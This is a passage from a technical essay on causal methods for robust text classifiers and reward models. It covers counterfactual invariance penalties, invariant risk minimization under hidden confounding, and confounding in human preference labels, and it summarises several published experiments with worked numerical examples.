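Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, an early pretrained language model, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. In one experiment, they attached one of two meaningless endings, chosen at random for each Amazon clothing review, to common words such as "the". They then selected reviews so that the ending was associated with the star rating, and treated the rating as a cause of the text. Swapping the endings after training changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty, which matches this causal structure, and for 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. A marginal penalty strong enough to make predictions stable greatly reduced accuracy.

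Other tests used sentiment as Z, with the star rating as its proxy. One model predicted whether readers found a review helpful, where the text causes the label. Another predicted whether the product was tagged as clothing, where the label causes the text. Swapping positive and negative adjectives changed the predictions less when the penalty matched the causal direction. For the clothing tag, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty.

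Matching penalties also gave the best accuracy when the association between sentiment and label changed, though they somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training set. In the helpfulness task, only 30% of positive reviews in the training data counted as helpful. When the figure rose to 80%, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. Veitch and colleagues had created this association by requiring different numbers of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews, so the test doesn't show how the penalties handle confounding that arises naturally.

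The inference test used an association that was already in the data. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, annotators read one sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. They often used words like "not" to write contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, and it reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty didn't help.

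Later results are less tidy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a larger language model, Llama-3 8B, to judge reviews from datasets they had altered so that every positive review involved one concept, such as food. They applied the penalties to the model that scored its answers during training. Their bias measure is zero when mentioning the concept doesn't push predictions either way. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset, ignoring the direction of the bias:

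| Reviews | Accuracy: no penalty | Marginal | Conditional | Bias: no penalty | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% | 97% | 98% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB films | 74% | 88% | 59% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 63% | 62% | 83% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias most in all three datasets, as we would expect if the reviewer's rating causes the text. But on film reviews it lowered accuracy by 15 points, while the marginal penalty raised it by 14. A model that often guesses can have little bias because it responds less to everything in the text. Knowing the causal direction would not have been enough to choose a penalty here.

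### Why balancing the data first can backfire

An engineer might try to remove the association between Z and the label by discarding or reweighting texts until the two are independent. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that this can create a new association. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed, and readers mark them as helpful at these rates:

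| | Detailed | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 50% |
| Negative | 50% | 10% |

Now we reweight the reviews so that half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews are helpful. Brief positive reviews gain weight because many of them are unhelpful, and detailed negative reviews gain weight because many of them are helpful. Afterwards, 40% of positive reviews are detailed, compared with 60% of negative ones. The marginal penalty would then discourage the model from using the level of detail, which it could have used freely before the reweighting.

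Schrouff and colleagues found this conflict when they predicted the helpfulness of Amazon reviews, where Z was an artificial word ending. On the original data, a strong enough marginal penalty made accuracy nearly constant as the association changed. On the balanced data, a medium penalty made the model less stable, and accuracy was lower at similar penalty strengths.

Schrouff and colleagues also tested a second nuisance factor, using images of handwritten digits. The recorded attribute was coloured noise, but the position of a green cross was also associated with the digit. Balancing the data for the noise and adding the conditional penalty left accuracy at chance in the worst-served group. They suspect that the model relied entirely on the cross. Text has many possible second factors, since someone who records politeness may not record education or mood.

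### When the author's intention sets both

A more basic problem is that the penalties rely on X₀ being independent of Z, either overall or among texts with the same label. An author's intention can easily make them dependent. For example, a customer whose shoes have split may intend to warn others, and so write a negative review that describes the defect precisely. Swapping the adjectives wouldn't change that description, so it belongs to X₀, but such descriptions appear mostly in negative reviews.

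Suppose 80% of negative reviews and 20% of positive ones are detailed, with equal numbers of each sentiment. Readers find 90% of detailed reviews helpful and 10% of brief ones. A model that predicts "helpful" only for detailed reviews is right 90% of the time and invariant to sentiment. But it predicts "helpful" for 80% of negative reviews and 20% of positive ones, so the marginal penalty still applies. A model that can use only the level of detail can satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z only by giving every review the same prediction, which is right half the time.

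Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation. They write that when X₀ and Z share a common cause, the procedure is "overly conservative" and discards more information than it needs to. The penalty could also lead a model to use the attribute it was supposed to ignore. A model that can detect sentiment could equalise its predictions, and so satisfy the independence condition, by requiring more evidence of helpfulness from negative reviews than from positive ones.

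The experiment with word endings could not reveal this problem, because the endings were assigned by coin toss and did not depend on any author's intention. Star ratings have the same problem when a reviewer's opinion causes both the words and the stars, but the stars record it imperfectly. If the opinion is also linked to Z, the text can remain associated with Z among reviews with the same star rating, so neither condition in the table is guaranteed to hold.

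Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that satisfying the independence conditions puts no limit on how far a model is from invariance. For example, if a model labels half of polite complaints and half of rude ones as urgent, its predictions are independent of politeness. Yet rewriting a complaint to change its politeness could never change the label, or always change it. Only edited texts or further assumptions can distinguish these cases.

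They also prove that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every variable, only a constant prediction is invariant. "Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, and language may contain many of the exceptions. A model could strip the artificial endings from Amazon reviews and recover the original words exactly. Politeness is harder to remove because it can influence which facts a customer mentions and how firmly they ask for a refund, so it may leave little of the text unaffected.

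### Attributes that a model has to use

Even a perfect training method would fail if Z were part of the meaning. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate irrelevant features from necessary ones using two probabilities:

- **Probability of necessity:** among texts that have the feature and a given label, the chance that replacing the feature would change the label.
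- **Probability of sufficiency:** among texts that lack both the feature and that label, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency for the sentiment of a film review. For a contradiction label, the word "not" scores high on necessity, since removing it often reverses a sentence's meaning, but low on sufficiency, since many sentences containing it are not contradictions. A model should ignore the director's name but must use "not" together with the words around it.

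Joshi and colleagues used MNLI to compare an irrelevant feature, "!!" added to the ends of sentences, with a necessary one, word overlap, which is the share of the second sentence's words that also appear in the first. When the labels were balanced, a model trained only on examples with "!!", or only on examples without it, did about as well on the other kind. A model trained only on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap was unrelated to the label during training. Erasing overlap from the model's internal representation also reduced its accuracy considerably, while erasing the punctuation made little difference.

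The conditional penalty probably helped with negation earlier because it discouraged the model from treating negation as sufficient to determine the label. That is a better aim than ignoring negation, since a fully invariant model couldn't distinguish "the gap will grow" from "the gap will not grow". The penalty requires much less than full invariance. A classifier that is always right gives the same prediction to every text with the same label, so it satisfies the condition however much it relies on "not".

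Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, estimate both probabilities word by word and train sentiment classifiers to rely on the words with the highest values. For a word that never makes a sentence more negative, the formulas simplify to

Necessity = 1 − P(positive | without the word) / P(positive | with the word)

Sufficiency = 1 − P(negative | with the word) / P(negative | without the word)

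where the rest of the sentence is the same. If a sentence has a 90% chance of being positive with "excellent" and 60% without it, the word's necessity is 1/3 and its sufficiency is 3/4. When the classifiers moved between one dataset of food reviews and two of film reviews, accuracy mostly rose by 1 to 3 points over ordinary training.

The formulas assume that the rest of the sentence accounts for all confounding, and that each word shifts sentiment in only one direction. "Not" breaks the second assumption because it makes "good" negative and "bad" more positive. The method is therefore least suited to words like "not", which Joshi and colleagues consider the most important kind.

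Before training a model to ignore a feature, an engineer can check whether the model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one language model propose simple patterns and another edit them out of texts while preserving the meaning. Removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability of the associated label for 9 of 10 patterns in BERT trained on MNLI, and for 6 of 10 in RoBERTa, a similar model with improved training. Although both models learned from the same data, RoBERTa did not rely on the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. On sentiment, the method found no pattern that the models used, and training against the correlated patterns didn't help.

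### Invariance in current language models

When a model writes whole answers, the analyst has to decide for each request whether an attribute should matter. A patient's sex is relevant to some medical questions and irrelevant to most questions about software. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the two answers should be the same, should differ, or may do either.

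Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained on conversations that never mentioned people, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a second model scores highly. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but widened the differences between demographic groups. Four modified objectives, applied only to pairs that should get the same answer, slowed this widening, but none prevented it.

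The most successful objective compares answers after swapping the demographic words. It takes the answers written for a man, changes "he" to "she" where needed, and scores them as replies to the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her. Training then reduces any difference between the average scores. Another objective made the model's word-by-word probabilities similar for the two prompts. It did well on yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers, which began alike and then diverged.

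Because the two prompts differ only in race or gender, this approach doesn't need X₀ to be independent of Z. It avoids the problem of the author's intention, but only for attributes expressed in a few words that can be swapped without changing the request. Rewriting a complaint to be polite is harder, and Priest's rewrites altered facts in the process. Equal average scores are also weaker than invariance, since two groups could receive different advice that the scoring model rates equally.

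## Does invariance still help when the confounder is unrecorded?

The penalties for counterfactual invariance can be used only if the attribute that the model should ignore was recorded. If it wasn't, an engineer who knows which forum or hospital each text came from can still look for relationships that hold in all of them. This works when some part of the text is related to the label in the same way everywhere. A hidden confounder can make all these relationships vary between sources, and enforcing invariance will then discard useful information.

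### Learning from several environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of a model that has to tell cows from camels. Suppose green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. An ordinary model, trained to minimise the average error on the pooled pictures, learns that grass means cow. But the change from 80% to 90% suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable, and pooling hides this change.

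Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore keeps the sources apart and treats each as an environment, e. It divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a final classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average error in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), provided that w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) in each environment separately.

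The condition means that refitting w to the same features in any single environment would not reduce the error there. For the usual measures of error, this requires E[Y | Φ(X)] to be the same in every environment.

This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ × [dR_e(w × Φ)/dw at w = 1]² }

The penalty is positive if scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would reduce the error in some environment.

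The paper's main example has three variables. In a forum, they could be the quality of a post (X₁), the votes it gets (Y), and the warmth of a thank-you note that the author adds afterwards (X₂):

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose σ² is 10 in one forum and 20 in another. A regression of votes on quality alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on quality and the thank-you note gives the note a coefficient of 0.91 in the first forum and 0.95 in the second, so ordinary training relies mostly on the note. Only the regression on quality alone is stable. It is also the causal one, and it would still work in a forum whose members never say thank you.

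### How a hidden context breaks the assumption

Nothing unrecorded influences both the post and the votes in that example. Now let U be how badly a software update went, which forum members know but the dataset omits. X is how harsh a post's wording is, and Y is how annoyed members take its author to be:

X = γU + N
Y = X + U

N is all other variation in wording. U and N are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In a blunt forum, γ = 1, and people write more harshly after a worse update. In an ironic forum, γ = −1, and when an update is worse, people praise it more warmly, as in "Great, another update". Members of both forums combine the words with what they know about the update.

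For a given update, one more unit of harshness always adds one unit of perceived annoyance, so the causal slope is 1. But the best slope for predicting Y from X is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = (γ² + 1 + γ) / (γ² + 1) = 1 + γ / (γ² + 1)

This is 1.5 in the blunt forum, where harsh words also suggest a bad update, and 0.5 in the ironic forum, where they suggest a good one.

| Predictor | Mean squared error, blunt forum | Mean squared error, ironic forum |
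|---|---|---|
| 1.5X | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5X | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| X (the causal slope) | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 5 | 1 |

If a predictor uses X, refitting would improve it in at least one forum, whatever weight it gives to harshness. Only the constant prediction in the last row therefore satisfies IRM's condition. The causal predictor has the same error in both forums, but it fails the condition because refitting would reduce that error in each.

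Ordinary training on equal numbers of posts from each forum gives a slope of 1, which matches the causal slope only because the two biases cancel. If 90% of the posts came from the blunt forum, the slope would be 1.4.

Members read posts by the same rule throughout, Y = X + U. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) makes the general point that when some causes of a label are unobserved, the label's relationship with the observed causes can change even if the mechanism producing the label does not.

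Whether this happens with text depends on who supplies the labels. Randomly assigned strangers don't know how the update went, so IRM's assumption is much more plausible for their labels. The assumption fails for the authors' own labels of "Great, another update" in the earlier example, because the same words would need a different prediction in each forum.

### How many environments does it take?

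Even when invariant features exist, IRM may need many environments to find them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment and d others do not. If the input is a linear function of all these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, some predictor satisfies IRM's condition, uses the d varying features, and has a lower training error than the invariant one.

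Suppose emoji and exclamation marks are both signs of annoyance, and their links with it have these strengths:

| | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Forum B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Each clue is unstable, but if both vary equally within each forum, their sum predicts annoyance equally well in A and B, so IRM would treat the sum as invariant. A third forum would expose the problem unless the strengths of the two clues also added up to 1 there. Writing styles can differ in hundreds of ways, so an engineer might need hundreds of forums.

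When the input is a nonlinear function of the features, even that may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on almost all the training data but behaves like an ordinary model in any environment different enough from the training data. If the unstable correlations reverse there, it is nearly always wrong. This flaw barely raises IRM's penalty, because the inputs that would reveal it are so rare in training. They prove only that such a predictor exists, so training might not find it. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of IRM can generalise worse than ordinary training even on very simple problems modelled on IRM's motivating examples.

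### A compromise between causal and accurate

IRM requires the derivative of the error to be zero in every environment. A hidden confounder keeps the derivatives from being zero even for the causal predictor, so *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) requires only that they be equal across environments.

For a predictor bX in the forum example, the derivative is proportional to the average of X(Y − bX). Suppose both forums are blunt (γ = 1), but N has a variance of 1 in one and 2 in the other. The best slopes are 1.5 and 1.33, so IRM again allows only a constant. The averages are

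2(1 − b) + 1 and 3(1 − b) + 1

which are equal only at b = 1. The new condition therefore finds the causal slope although nobody recorded U.

The invariance condition fails when one forum is blunt and the other ironic, because the averages are then 2(1 − b) + 1 and 2(1 − b) − 1, which differ by 2 for every b. Bellot and van der Schaar's proof assumes that the mechanisms are the same in every environment, and a change in γ violates this assumption. Causal Dantzig, an older method, uses the same condition for linear models. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) notes that Causal Dantzig also needs the environments to differ through specific additive changes.

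Bellot and van der Schaar don't recommend always using the causal predictor. They minimise

average error + λ × (variance of the derivatives across environments)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and a very large λ can produce the causal predictor. Intermediate values are useful because the causal predictor ignores the confounder. If the variance of U in a blunt forum rises from 1 to 4, the causal slope's error also rises from 1 to 4, while the error of a slope of 1.5 rises only from 0.5 to 1.25. The causal predictor is safer if people start to write differently, but not if updates become more erratic.

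The method was tested on X-rays, voice recordings and health records, but not on text. On pneumonia X-rays, where the link between hospital and diagnosis reversed at test time, accuracy was 53% with ordinary training, 59% with IRM and 63% with the compromise. In a more direct test of hidden confounding, patients' ages were removed from heart failure data, and the models predicted survival in a study left out of training. The figures, in the same order, were 75.4%, 75.6% and 77.6%. The theoretical guarantee covers only shifts in the same direction as the differences among the training environments.

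### Inferring the hidden group

Another approach is to infer which context each text probably came from. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the confounder, Z, divides the data into a few hidden groups. The groups' shares may change between sources, but the way inputs and labels arise within each group must stay the same. Training requires either a proxy, S, or data from several sources, only one of which needs labels.

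With a proxy, the method has three steps:

1. Learn how likely each group is for a given input by using the groups to predict the proxy: P(S | X) = Σ_z P(S | Z = z) P(Z = z | X).
2. Train a separate predictor for each group, and average their predictions using those probabilities as weights.
3. Estimate the groups' shares in the new data from its unlabelled inputs, and adjust the weights.

Suppose half of all threads in the training data follow a failed update. "Great, another update" is equally common in both kinds of thread, but members read it as annoyed 90% of the time after a failed update and 10% of the time otherwise. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance of annoyance. In a new forum, only 20% of threads follow a failed update. Multiplying the original 50% shares by 0.2/0.5 and 0.8/0.5 gives shares of 20% and 80%, and the prediction falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

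To estimate the 20%, the model needs other posts that clearly reveal their context, such as complaints about lost files. Prashant and colleagues assume that every group has some such inputs, and argue that this becomes more likely as inputs contain more information. The assumption therefore suits text, but if members of the new forum respond to failed updates with irony instead of complaints, the model will underestimate how many updates failed. The method also can't handle a context that never occurred in training.

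In simulations, the method's accuracy on shifted data was 90%, compared with 48% for ordinary training and at most 52% for six other methods. On five prediction tasks that used US census data and no text, it beat ordinary training by 0.3 to 10.6 percentage points. In the employment task, the hidden confounder was disability, and the minority group's share rose from 5% in training to 95% in the test. The method's accuracy on that task was 71%, compared with 67% for ordinary training.

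Prashant and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2023) and Tsai and colleagues (2024), which need more information. Besides proxies, these methods typically need "concepts", variables that carry the input's influence on the label. For forum posts, the day's crash reports could be a proxy for a bad update, and a note of whether the post describes a fault could be a concept. Tsai and colleagues' method can do without concepts if several labelled sources have proxies. Both methods also need proxies from the new source and access to its data during training. In the simulations, Tsai and colleagues' method did little better than ordinary training, but the test was unfair because Prashant and colleagues had given it random noise in place of an input it needed.

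### Tests on language

Early tests of IRM on language were discouraging. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2021. On WILDS, a benchmark whose text tasks include detecting toxic comments and predicting review ratings, IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. In a study of MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of writing, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

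*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to language models themselves. Its models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, are tiny by current standards, so the scores are outdated. All environments shared the main network, but each had its own output layer. The model averaged the layers' predictions. Training alternated between environments, each time updating that environment's output layer and the shared network.

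In one experiment, gendered words such as "he" and "she" were swapped in part of the data. Ordinary training needed equal amounts of swapped and original text to remove the gender bias. The invariant method did equally well with only a tenth as much swapped text as original.

The gains were smaller when the environments were natural ones, such as film subtitles and news. DistilBERT's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts words better, fell from 31.5 to 30.3 on unfamiliar types of text and from 26.0 to 20.3 on familiar ones. A method that works by discarding source-specific clues should help most with unfamiliar text, so part of the improvement probably came from something other than invariance.

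Grunenwald and colleagues' own experiments are more favourable to IRM, and one set includes a hidden confounder. They simulated a coin toss that influenced each text's label and inserted words indicating the result. These words were correct 99% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but always wrong in the final test.

| Accuracy | Familiar texts: ordinary training | Familiar texts: IRM | Clue reversed: ordinary training | Clue reversed: IRM |
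|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of book reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Topic of news articles | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Genre of films | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

IRM learned to rely less on the inserted words, as intended. But the coin toss influenced the label in the same way everywhere and was unrelated to the rest of the text, so the original content remained equally informative. The experiment therefore satisfied IRM's assumption by design. It doesn't show what would happen in the blunt and ironic forums, where the confounder affects the content.

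Grunenwald and colleagues also used an existing correlation between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype for 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with IRM.

Results were mixed when they inserted actors' names into film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly into positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy from 57% to 67% when the name was misleading, but lowered it from 76% to 72% on unaltered reviews. They trained only the last layer of DistilBERT in all these experiments, so a fully trained large model might behave differently.

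### Which predictor is best?

The choice between IRM and ordinary training depends partly on how often the unstable clues will mislead. If future texts mix the familiar and reversed kinds in the table above, IRM is more accurate overall when the reversed kind makes up more than 21% of book reviews, 20% of news articles or 24% of film descriptions. Below those shares, ordinary training is more accurate, though an engineer who cares most about the worst-served source might still choose IRM.

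Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition under which an invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance. Every environment must have a possible counterpart in which the rest of the input provides no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the counterpart is the same dog in front of a green screen. If every photograph the model will receive shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background always helps predict the label, and ignoring it is a mistake.

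The forum example fails this condition. The best slope lies between 0.5 and 1.5 for every value of γ, so harsh wording is informative in every forum, yet the only invariant predictor ignores it. The causal slope is a much better cautious choice, with an error of 1 whatever γ is. But an engineer could learn it only from an experiment that varied the wording independently of the update, or from labels by strangers who didn't know about the update.

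*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should learn a different relationship for each environment when a hidden confounder shifts. Across tabular datasets on subjects such as income and hospital readmission, XGBoost, an ordinary method, averaged 77% accuracy on new environments, while IRM averaged 65%. Both averages are over randomly chosen settings, which may have hurt IRM more because it also needs a well-chosen penalty strength. Restricting XGBoost to variables that earlier researchers classed as causal lowered its accuracy to 70%. The extra variables may have helped by acting as proxies for hidden confounders. For forum posts, the date or the software version could also be proxies.

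Learning separate relationships helps in a new environment only if the model can identify which one applies. In the forum example, it can't do this from unlabelled posts, because X has the same distribution in the blunt and ironic forums. Real posts contain other clues to a forum's style, but a model can use them only if it was trained on similar forums.

A few labels from the new forum are more useful. If an engineer fits a slope to ten labelled posts from either forum, the expected error on further posts is about 0.56, compared with 1 for the causal slope and 0.5 for the best possible slope. With three labelled posts, the fitted slope does no better than the causal one. Real text has thousands of features instead of one, so adapting a model to it generally takes many more labels. Until those labels are available, the causal predictor is the safer choice if γ could have either sign.

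## Do human preference labels have the same hidden causes?

Some preference labels have the same hidden causes. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers. If the person choosing also wrote the prompt, their unstated purpose can influence both the prompt and the choice, much as a bad update influenced both posts and votes in the forum example. Hired raters who receive prompts at random don't create this problem. Researchers have found both influences, but they haven't shown how much bias results among real users. The better-documented distortions, such as a liking for confident answers, are effects of the text itself.

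### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score, r(q, a), where q is the prompt and a is the answer. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley-Terry formula:

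P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(q, A) − r(q, B)]))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A has a 73% chance of being chosen over B. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Comparing two answers cancels the effects of some hidden causes. A reviewer's habit of giving everything five stars distorts star ratings, but being equally generous to both answers doesn't change which one a rater prefers. A rater's trait affects preference labels only if it changes how much better one answer seems than the other.

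### Who wrote the prompt?

The causal graph has these arrows:

- Prompt → answers → rater's reading → choice
- Prompt → rater's reading, because the rater judges the answers against the request
- Rater's aims and background → reading and choice
- Rater's aims and background → prompt, but only if the rater wrote it

The last arrow opens a back-door path: answers ← prompt ← aims → choice. Holding the prompt fixed when comparing answers blocks this path, since the rater's aims affect the answers only through the prompt. But few prompts recur word for word, so a reward model has to learn from similar prompts, and it learns the preferences of the people who write them.

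Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialist topics and also like detailed answers. Suppose that doctors write 90% of the prompts about a certain drug on one website, and that 80% of doctors choose a technical answer over a plain one, compared with 30% of patients.

| Who chooses | Share choosing the technical answer |
|---|---|
| Authors of the prompts (90% doctors) | 75% |
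| Random raters (10% doctors) | 35% |
| Authors of the same prompts on a new site (20% doctors) | 40% |

A reward model trained on the first row would favour technical answers on the new site, where most people want plain ones. The random raters' labels are not confounded, but they would mislead a developer about the first site, where three quarters of the people asking prefer the technical answer. Labels from the people who wrote the prompts are therefore the better guide if a chatbot's users stay the same, but they become misleading when the mix of users changes.

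The gap between intended and perceived meaning also appears in preference labels, because the prompt has a human author. A stranger who judges answers to "Explain how vaccines work" can't tell whether the prompt's author is revising for an exam or reassuring a nervous child.

Users' aims can also influence which answers they see. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users write a prompt and compare two anonymous answers. In 19% of the votes, the users had picked the pair of models themselves. This seems to have had little effect on the estimates for formatting, which were similar when only random pairs were used. Users can also skip voting, so people who found an answer to their taste may be overrepresented among those who vote.

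### Does the confounding need an author's intention?

A language model probably does not mean anything by its answers in the way a customer means to be polite. But the prompt and the model's training influence all of an answer's properties, so these properties can vary together without an intention behind them. Confounding between separate properties therefore also affects preference labels.

In the French votes, one standard deviation more bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning before Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for which model wrote each answer. After the adjustment, the increase was 11%, enough to raise an even chance to about 53%. For longer sentences, it fell from 24% to 2%. Models that use more bold text or longer sentences evidently tend to win for other reasons too. Arenas record the model, so analysts can adjust for it. The remaining 11% may reflect content, since a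 well-organised answer has more headings and key points to put in bold. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed could separate the effects of the two.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how correlations between properties of answers affect a reward model. They took answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and computed which answer should win by weighting truthfulness 1/4 and instruction-following 3/4. They then trained reward models on sets of answers with different correlations between the two properties. The hard test used pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

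| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63. A formula supplied the labels, so no rater's aims were involved, and the losses come entirely from weak overlap between the properties.

### Evidence on raters' aims

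Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found evidence in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that raters' traits are linked both to what they ask and to what they prefer. They recruited 1,500 people, who wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models at once. The researchers tested whether gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted the topic of a prompt. Of the estimated associations, 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel.

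People whose prompts meant the same thing also differed in which answers they preferred. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants wrote near-identical prompts asking whether God exists. Overall, 84% of the groups of similar prompts came from people at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. The link between background and prompt therefore seems fairly weak, at least for recorded demographics. A person's purpose in asking may be more closely tied to the prompt, but the demographic analysis didn't measure it.

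A second study shows how much a prompt leaves out about its author's tastes. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 votes from Arena, a website that works much like Compar:IA and assigns the models at random. They estimated that a user with average tastes would choose an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, but that 42% of users would prefer the answer without the table. They then simulated a system that picks among ten models' answers. With only the prompt and the answers, the system picked an answer that beat the best single model's 54% of the time. When it also had the user's tastes, its pick won 65% of the time.

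Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as separate, so some of this variation may come from people judging differently on different occasions rather than from differences between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time if they had called it slightly better.

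Fradkin and colleagues also found that the appeal of length depends on the prompt. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time on an average prompt and 66% on prompts that scored higher on one of their three measures. Perhaps those prompts need longer answers, or perhaps people who like long answers write such prompts more often. The researchers exclude the second explanation by assuming that users' tastes are independent of their prompts. They acknowledge that choosing models at random doesn't guarantee this independence, because users write the prompts.

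Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated the effects of a strong link between the rater's aim and the type of prompt. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer to requests for help and the more harmless answer to attempts to provoke harmful answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had added artificial labels for what each kind of rater would choose on the other kind of prompt. They varied how often the rater's aim matched the prompt in training. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

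| Training examples where aim and prompt matched | Basic model, matched tests | Basic model, mismatched tests | Adversarial model, mismatched tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

On mismatched tests, the basic model's advantage over guessing fell from 10 points to 5. Training penalized the adversarial model if a second network could infer the rater's aim from the model's internal representation of the text. This penalty discouraged the model from relying on the type of prompt, and it helped as long as the training data contained some mismatched examples.

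The last row matches the original dataset, so a perfect link between aim and prompt does occur in real training data, although the researchers who collected that data created the link deliberately. The simulation is also easier than the usual problem in one respect, because every reward model received the rater's aim as an input, whereas Arena users don't normally state why they asked a question. The aim in the simulation was therefore a recorded confounder with poor overlap.

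### Hired raters have aims too

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, three to five annotators independently compared two models' answers to the same prompt. Even if developers assign annotators at random, the annotators' aims influence their choices. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that many instructions are too vague to establish what annotators should judge. With such instructions, the reward model learns an average over the annotators' own aims.

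That average depends on which raters developers keep. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the more consistent half of raters rated content 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Excluding raters changes whose judgement counts, so it can change the result even when raters are assigned to texts at random.

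Simple choices also don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose 80% of students slightly prefer an answer about college that leaves out grants, while the 20% who can't afford the fees badly need that information. The choices would favour leaving out grants by four to one. *Distributional Preference Learning* uses a similar example to show that standard training can give too little weight to a minority with strong preferences. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because the problem comes from averaging people's choices.

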